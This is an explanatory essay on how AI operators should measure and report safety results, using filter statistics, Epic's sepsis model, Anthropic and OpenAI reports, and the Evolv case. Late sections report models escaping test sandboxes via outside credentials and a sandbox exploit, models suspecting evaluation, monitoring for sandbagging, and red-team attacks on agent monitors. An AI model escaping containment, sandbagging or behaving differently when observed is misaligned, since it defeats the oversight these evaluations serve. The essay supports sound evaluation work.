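*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on medical side effects, warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. An operator that announces "no incidents in six months" should expect the same questions about its monitoring. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use the rule of three for some side effects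 not seen in trials, and advises against estimating frequencies from voluntary reports by patients and doctors. Complaints from a chatbot's users have the same weakness. The paper also notes that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, so the result should be stated as an upper limit. After 2,000 trials without a failure, a company can say that the failure rate is probably below 0.15%, but not that it is 0.15%.

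### How many blocked requests are harmful

So far the calculations have concerned only harmful prompts. Real traffic consists almost entirely of harmless ones, and this changes what the filter's blocks mean. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, that the filter detects 99% of those, and that it wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
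| Blocked | 99 | 5,000 | 5,099 |
| Let through | 1 | 994,900 | 994,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,099 blocked requests are harmful, or about 2%. In general, if $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $\pi$ the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), then

$$\text{harmful share of blocked requests} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The filter's test would not reveal this. If the staff had sent it 2,000 harmless prompts alongside the 2,000 harmful ones, it would have blocked 10 of the harmless ones, and 99.5% of its blocks would have been correct. The two results differ only because half of the test prompts are harmful, compared with one in 10,000 real requests. On a service where one request in 100 is harmful, about two thirds of the blocks would be correct.

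Readers can easily take "blocks 99% of dangerous requests" to mean "99% of what it blocks is dangerous". Operators can make the same mistake. If a company announced how many "dangerous requests" its filter stopped last year by counting every block, the total would, on these figures, include about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. The same arithmetic applies to the weapons scanners that the American company Evolv sells to schools. Hardly any pupils carry weapons, so even a modest false alarm rate means that most alarms are false.

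For half of the blocks to be correct, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. By the rule of three, it would then need about 30,000 independent harmless prompts without a false alarm to support that figure. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on what happens after a block. If a student sees a polite refusal and rephrases the question, 5,000 false alarms per million may be acceptable for stopping 99 people who want a chemical weapon. That many false alarms probably isn't acceptable if each block suspends an account or sends an alert to an overworked security team.

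The operator can measure part of this directly. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen blocked requests, they should find about four harmful ones, which is enough to show that most blocks are mistakes. Misses are much harder to find in real traffic, because on these figures only one in nearly a million requests that get through is harmful. This is why operators rely on tests for their detection rates and should publish the false alarm rate next to them, with the base rate if they can estimate it.

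### Other true numbers that mislead

Some figures mislead because of how the operator chose them. A model's answers vary from one run to the next because it picks its words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, points out that two tests of the same model can produce scores further apart than the published gap between two models. Suppose a filter truly blocks 98.5% of requests, and the operator tests it on five fresh sets of 2,000 independent prompts. The best of the five scores will be about 98.8% on average. If the operator publishes only that score, the failure rate will appear a fifth lower than it is. The same thing happens when an operator tests five equally good versions of a filter, picks the one with the highest score, and advertises it using that score.

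Publishing the average of every run solves this problem, but repeating prompts does not replace writing new ones. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong, and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

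A second problem is grading error. Many tests use another AI model to decide whether an answer was harmful, and when failures are rare, a small grading error can greatly distort the failure count. If the grader detects only half of the harmful answers, the company really had 40 failures, not 20, and its true score was 98%. If the grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly marks 1% of successful blocks as failures, all 20 failures could be grading mistakes.

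*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The sample has to be large. If people read 100 of the 1,980 answers that the grader passed and find nothing wrong, the rule of three still allows for about 59 hidden failures, which would put the true block rate near 96%. For a test of this size, the company might as well have people read all 1,980, which would take 33 hours at a minute each.

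A relative figure doesn't show how large the problem was to begin with. "Our new filter halves failures" could describe a fall from 40% to 20% or from 1% to 0.5%. Anthropic reported the results for its first classifiers properly by giving both jailbreak success rates, 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Readers can work out that the classifiers stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that used to succeed, and that about one attempt in 23 still worked.

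The halving might not even be real. If the new filter fails on 10 of the same 2,000 prompts and the old one failed on 20, the improvement is half a percentage point. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2} \approx 0.27 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the improvement then runs from just below zero to about one point, so the company can't rule out luck. But it tested both filters on the same prompts, and Miller recommends comparing them prompt by prompt. If the new filter caught 10 of the 20 prompts the old one missed and made no new mistakes, the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 0.8 points, and the improvement is convincing, provided the 10 prompts were not variants of one template. An outsider can do this calculation only if the company publishes its results for each prompt.

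Average rates quoted as protection against determined attackers are the hardest numbers to interpret. An average gives every test prompt equal weight, but an attacker looks for one that works. If all the filter's failures came from one template, an attacker who discovers that template faces a 50% block rate. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study, found that published defences were far weaker than first reported.

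Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. Failures might not be independent, though. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes AI agents that always fail on the same tasks from agents that fail unpredictably, and notes that the two can have identical accuracy. It draws this distinction in discussing reliability, and describes predictable failures as easier to fix. The distinction also matters for filters. Repeated attempts will eventually get past a filter that fails at random, but they may not get past one that always fails on the same few prompts until somebody finds one of those prompts and shares it.

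Anthropic's figure of one serious hole in 198,000 attempts is more informative as a measure of effort than as a rate. "Our testers found one serious hole in 1,700 hours" gives a rough idea of how hard the filter is to beat. "0.005 per thousand queries" sounds like the chance that a given attack succeeds, which it isn't, because the testers were learning as they went and a hole keeps working until Anthropic closes it. Confidence intervals don't help much, since they assume the attacks were sampled from a stable population.

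### What current guidance asks for

Few researchers have followed even the basic statistical advice. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. They selected these from 46,114 articles in the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading AI conferences, using keyword searches, an AI model and 29 expert reviewers. Only 16.0% of the selected articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Although 78.2% defined the quality they were measuring, almost half of those definitions were contested. The review gives "harmlessness" as an example, which is a problem for operators who want to advertise it.

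These counts are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so it doesn't measure how operators behave. But it covers papers that had passed review at the field's most selective conferences, and marketing departments are unlikely to be more careful. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors report and justify their sample size and give uncertainty estimates for all primary scores. They also recommend error analysis, which in the running example would have shown whether one template was responsible.

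NIST's guidance is voluntary and partly still in draft. In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, for comment until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but also for people who read the reports when deciding what to buy. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark covers. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items along with the totals, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

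The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and argued that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable performance. They also wanted evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally in an average. This seems right for a safety claim, since a company would report the same 99% whether its model's twenty failures were vague answers about chemical weapons or working recipes for them.

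In AI 800-3, its February document on statistics, NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the capability of each AI model. In NIST's tests, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires extra assumptions that the evaluator has to check. An operator that publishes an interval from this method should therefore also publish the statistical model behind it.

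None of this guidance fits a filter exactly. The NIST draft focuses on model capabilities, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft but explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and the testing of safeguards, including automated refusal tests. An operator can take its intervals and sample sizes from these documents, but for now it has to decide for itself how to report the results of people's attempts to break the filter.

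## What an operator's own testing can support

Confidence intervals account for chance in the choice of test prompts, but not for a company testing the wrong thing or leaving out a bad result, both of which can happen in internal validation.

### What insiders do better

Operators can run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI can use private conversations to estimate how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, and Anthropic can test a model with its safeguards switched off.

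Insiders can also discover that a safeguard isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outsiders attacking Claude's public website would not have found this gap. The public knows about it because Anthropic published the numbers in a risk report.

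Insiders can also test a model sooner, since Anthropic's staff can do so before anyone outside the company has heard of it. External review takes longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, began its official review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 6 March and published its findings in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

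But being an insider also creates problems. Staff may build a test from the material used to develop the product, so that the product does well by repeating what it learned. The company loses money when a release is delayed, and it also chooses what to test, what counts as a pass and who signs off. Outsiders can't count failures that the company doesn't report. Recent AI models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

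### Epic's sepsis warnings

The clearest measured gap between internal and external validation comes from hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients with sepsis do better with early treatment. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff.

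Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They found an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

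The researchers counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6. Their published figures imply the following results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The detection rate was therefore 33% and the false alarm rate 17%. Staff would have received alerts for 18% of hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts would have been for patients with sepsis. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) treats the AUC of 0.63 as the share of patients classified correctly, which is a different measure. At this threshold the model was right in about 80% of hospitalisations, while a model that never raised an alert would have been right in 93%.

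The weakness in Epic's testing was how it defined sepsis, not the size of its sample. The company developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, more than ten times as many as the Michigan study. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from hospitals' billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, while hospitals need warning of the cases their doctors have missed. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

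Later research supports this explanation. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a 2024 study in which the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they included only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

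Epic disputed the Michigan findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's argument that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. The researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would indeed have produced fewer alerts, but it would also have missed more patients. It would not have changed the AUC, which summarises performance across every threshold.

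The company added that its model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but the model would have issued about 38 alerts for each such patient. A model with a mediocre score can still help if staff respond well to it. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported a study by its own physicians in which emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes when staff had access to Epic's alerts.

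Epic has since replaced the model. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and that it had adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can fine-tune the new version on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This time, the external results supported Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86.

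The original model also performed better in the 2026 study than in the 2021 one. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, so some hospitals may have got roughly the performance Epic promised. A developer that publishes one figure for every customer hides this variation. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

Even the new model's good scores need careful wording. When the researchers set it to detect 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. On Epic's advice, they also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model therefore gave a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases there, but a hospital that read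 only the 60% detection rate would not know about the exclusion.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

A company can also reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

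The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as 16 who put it at 49%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

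The survey's wording also suggested the answer the company expected. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey as a main input on "ruling out" a higher level of risk, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing could lead employees to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, because its earlier experiments on software developers had shown how hard this is.

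Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the most reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But following up only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, and a company looking for errors should have asked them as well.

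One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nevertheless wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. It proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50%. This version is barely longer than Anthropic's but would give readers a very different idea of how much the survey showed.

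Even a perfect survey would have shown only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that a model could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to justify it.

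METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The statement was therefore indefensible as Anthropic had argued it, even though the conclusion was true, and a sceptic who read only the risk report would have been right to reject it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, and published a second version of its review to reflect the change.

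In 2025, critics complained more broadly that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly do not support the claims based on them. They argued that testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do, and that companies don't explain why a given result means a model is safe. In the companies' defence, a model may be able to score highly without being dangerous, because tests leave out much of what real work requires, such as remembering things over a long project. If so, it is even more important for companies to explain which results would indicate danger.

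In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, Zvi agrees with the company that its new model did not cross the next threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have crossed it. If that score isn't set before testing, people under pressure to release a model can decide that the results are good enough after seeing them.

### OpenAI's figures on mental health conversations

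In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% in conversations involving psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, or unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. As evidence, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an estimate of the change in live traffic, psychiatrists' and psychologists' ratings of more than 1,800 responses, and automated tests on difficult conversations.

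| Subject | Fall in live traffic (estimate) | Fall in clinicians' ratings | Fall in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

(OpenAI gave the automated results as compliance scores. For psychosis and mania, for example, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.)

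All nine figures show an improvement, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But the clinicians, whose judgement most readers would trust more than a machine's, found a smaller improvement than the headline suggests. They also compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, while the traffic estimates and automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The gap between the results could mean that the automated scoring was too generous, or that the August version handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o had. OpenAI could have settled this by asking the clinicians to rate responses from the August version too.

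The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses, which OpenAI called fair. If they rated half of the responses as undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. With a less even split, chance agreement would be higher and kappa lower. Even experts, then, have no settled definition of "undesired response", though their ratings still have some use because some disagreements cancel out over hundreds of responses.

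The automated tests have a more serious weakness, because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations and used them both to train the model and to test it. If the guides recommend something that doesn't help people in a crisis, the model will learn to do it and still score well. Epic similarly used the same questionable definition of sepsis to build its model and to test it.

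The choice of conversations also favoured the new model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models had not handled well. If two models each fail in one conversation out of ten, independently of each other, a test made up entirely of the first model's failures would give the first model a score of 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, but it did not warn that the tests may also exaggerate the improvement.

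The headline is based on the live traffic estimates, which avoid this problem, but OpenAI gave only the percentage reduction, not the failure rate before or after. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them had one critical exchange with ChatGPT and the failure rate fell by 65%, from 20% to 7%, about 105 would still get a poor response, compared with about 10 if the rate fell from 2% to 0.7%.

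Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, publicly demanded proof. OpenAI could have largely met that demand, without releasing users' private messages, by publishing the failure rates for August and October, the number of conversations each rate was based on, and a sample of test conversations it had not used in training.

OpenAI was more open about some other results, including ones that a company seeking only good publicity would have left out. The addendum shows that the updated model's score on extremism fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.5%, and that its hallucination rate on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

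### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 produced an impressive improvement that is hard to interpret. The company put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside the sandbox:

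| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

If each model faced about 1,800 scenarios, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, which could easily be luck, while the gap between Mythos 5.2 and its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, is more than 300, which is too large to be luck. Some outside evidence also points to the older model's tendency to escape. Anthropic disclosed that an external tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, an incident the company rated as low severity.

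Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside testing harder to predict. The 3.1% result could mean that Mythos 5.2 has become less willing to escape, or that it has become better at recognising tests of whether it will.

More scenarios like these won't resolve this, because the model could recognise those too. Anthropic could compare the escape rate in scenarios where Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion with the rate in those where it didn't. If the model escaped much more often when it seemed unsuspecting, the overall figure would be too reassuring. Similar rates would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a model can suspect something without saying so. Anthropic also relies on other evidence, including monitoring during training,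 reviews of transcripts from internal use, external testing and research into how the model works inside. Transcripts of real work are especially useful because they show how the model behaves outside staged tests.

### Wording internal results, and why to publish them

An operator should say that it did the testing itself, and use verbs such as "tested", "found" and "estimated". It should avoid "verified" and "validated", which suggest an outside check. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that "in our internal testing" a new safety feature had left everyday chats "broadly comparable". This wording makes clear that OpenAI did the testing, but "broadly comparable" still needs a number.

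OpenAI could have opened its mental health update with the clinicians' findings: "Clinicians working with us found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from our new model than from GPT-4o, in difficult conversations that we selected. They agreed with each other about three quarters of the time." This would be less impressive than "65% to 80%", but readers would know what was compared and who made the judgements.

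A company that reports not finding something should say where it looked. Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. This is much better than saying the model doesn't sandbag, because the monitoring could have missed some cases. Readers would also need to know the monitoring's coverage and its detection rate for sandbagging.

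The operator should put any known reason for doubt next to the result. For the sandbox test, Anthropic could write:

> In our test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. It also more often identified the scenario as a possible test, so it may behave differently in real use.

When operators publish their own results, outsiders have more to check and can more easily decide where to look. The Michigan researchers could show that Epic's model fell short partly because Epic had reported a figure to compare with theirs. METR could challenge Anthropic's survey because the company had disclosed that five people initially gave a different answer. Some people might still prefer companies to wait for an outside check before publishing, since hospitals widely adopted Epic's model before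 independent researchers showed how poorly it could perform.

Outside checks can also take years. Three years passed between the release of Epic's first model and the Michigan study, and about four between the release of its second and the study at four health systems. AI companies replace their models far more often, so if operators didn't publish their own results, many versions would be replaced before anyone had published anything about their safety. In the meantime, a hospital or school can read an operator's figures and still decide that they aren't enough to rely on.

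The strongest reason for operators to publish their own findings is that internal tests and reviews often find problems first. If operators had to wait for outside verification, Anthropic would have had an excuse not to disclose the 133 million exchanges that its filters never screened.

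## What counts as independent verification

An operator that controls an outside check can make it as weak as an internal one. Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, said in its marketing that a report on the scanners came from "a trusted, fully independent third party". In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment behind the report and worked with the third party to remove negative findings.

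### Evolv's scanners

Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and the FTC counted its scanners in more than 800 of them. In its complaint, the agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

In October 2022, someone stabbed a student at school with a seven-inch knife that an Evolv scanner had reportedly failed to detect. School officials then made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC does not define that figure, but because few students carry weapons, it probably means that about half of unarmed students set off an alarm. At a school of 1,000, that would be roughly 500 needless searches every morning.

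Evolv introduced a new setting in 2023 to catch more knives. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. According to the FTC's complaint, these steps made the system more like a cheaper metal detector. Evolv's advertisements had promised both better detection and fewer false alarms, but on the FTC's account a school had to choose between them.

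The complaint's second count concerns the report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the complaint alleges that Evolv did not disclose that it had helped design the test and edit the report, or that it had sponsored luncheons at the centre's conferences. A manufacturer may have good reasons to help design a test of its own product, since it knows how the product works. The alleged deception was calling the result fully independent without disclosing this help.

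Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The company agreed to an order, which the FTC sent to a judge for approval. The order forbids Evolv to misrepresent any material aspect of its scanners' performance, including detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but neither requirement obliges it to commission a better test.

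### The parts of independence

A reader who sees the word "independent" can ask who chose the question, who designed the test, who paid, who controlled access, and who could stop or edit publication. The allegations against Evolv concern test design, editing, and minor payments in the form of lunches.

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies checks by who carries them out. The first party supplies the product. A second party has an interest in using it, as a buyer does, and a third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. Anthropic's survey of its own staff was a first-party check. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model were arguably a second party, because their university's hospitals are Epic customers, and customers have good reason to look for faults.

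A third party in this sense may still take the supplier's money, as certification bodies usually do. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems, software and hardware, is more demanding and describes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not help build the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine, how and when, and can report without the developer's approval.
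- Financial independence means that somebody other than the developer controls their budget, so the developer can't end the work by cutting off the money.

This list does not include access, perhaps because the standard suits large engineering projects where a customer can order the developer to cooperate. AI companies rarely have such a customer, and access has become the main subject of dispute.

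METR, the evaluation organisation that criticised Anthropic's survey, is financially independent of the companies it assesses but still needs their cooperation. Donations provide most of its funding. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take gifts made by or at the direction of frontier AI companies' employees. It also commits to disclosing any conflict of interest it could not remove in its reports on companies. However, the companies give it substantial free use of their models, and it can't examine their internal systems unless they give it access.

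In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. A year earlier, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers.

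The assessors' access is limited, though. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

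The choice of interviewees is probably the most serious of these restrictions, because OpenAI has least reason to list an employee who thinks the official account is wrong. The right to ask for others helps, and it would help more if the assessors published how many requests OpenAI refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise, and that conclusion seems fair.

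Control over publication has been just as contentious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it only redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over whole reports.

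A report that the operator has the right to approve isn't independent verification, however good the work behind it. If the report is favourable, readers can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

### Reviewing, testing, reproducing and auditing

Companies use "external review" to mean at least four activities, which produce very different evidence. In the lightest, a reviewer comments on the operator's argument by reading the evidence and judging whether it supports the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. This can expose bad reasoning with little effort. But as the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI) points out in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), documents describe how a company intended its safeguards to work. A reviewer who read only the design of Anthropic's biological weapons filters could not have discovered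 that they were off for contractors' traffic.

Testing the system produces new evidence. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the monitors that watch Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The exercise provided a lot of evidence about the monitors METR attacked but little about the others.

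To reproduce a result, an outsider reruns the operator's test with the same prompts and scoring. The Frontier Model Forum reports that this often exposes mistakes in how the developer ran the test, or shows that the model reacts to small changes in wording. It suggests concentrating on surprising results and those close to a danger threshold. But rerunning a test exactly also repeats its faults. If an outside laboratory sent the filter in the running example the same 2,000 prompts, it would probably get about 99% again and learn nothing about requests in Spanish.

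An auditor examines the organisation by reading records, interviewing staff and comparing what the company does with a law, a standard or the company's own policy. Brundage and colleagues argue for audits of whole companies because a developer runs many models at once, and a correct check of the best-known product may not cover a riskier model used inside the company. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Compliance audits are limited because a company can comply fully with a weak policy.

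The Frontier Model Forum also treats outside experts' work designing tests for a developer's own team as third-party assessment, though it acknowledges that this work is meant more to add expertise than to evaluate safety claims. If the developer directs the work, it is internal validation, and calling it "external review" would mislead most readers. The Forum even allows a developer's own employees to do "open-ended assessment" if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues disagree, holding that a company's internal audit department is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

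### What METR took on trust in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It was also unusually open about what it could not check.

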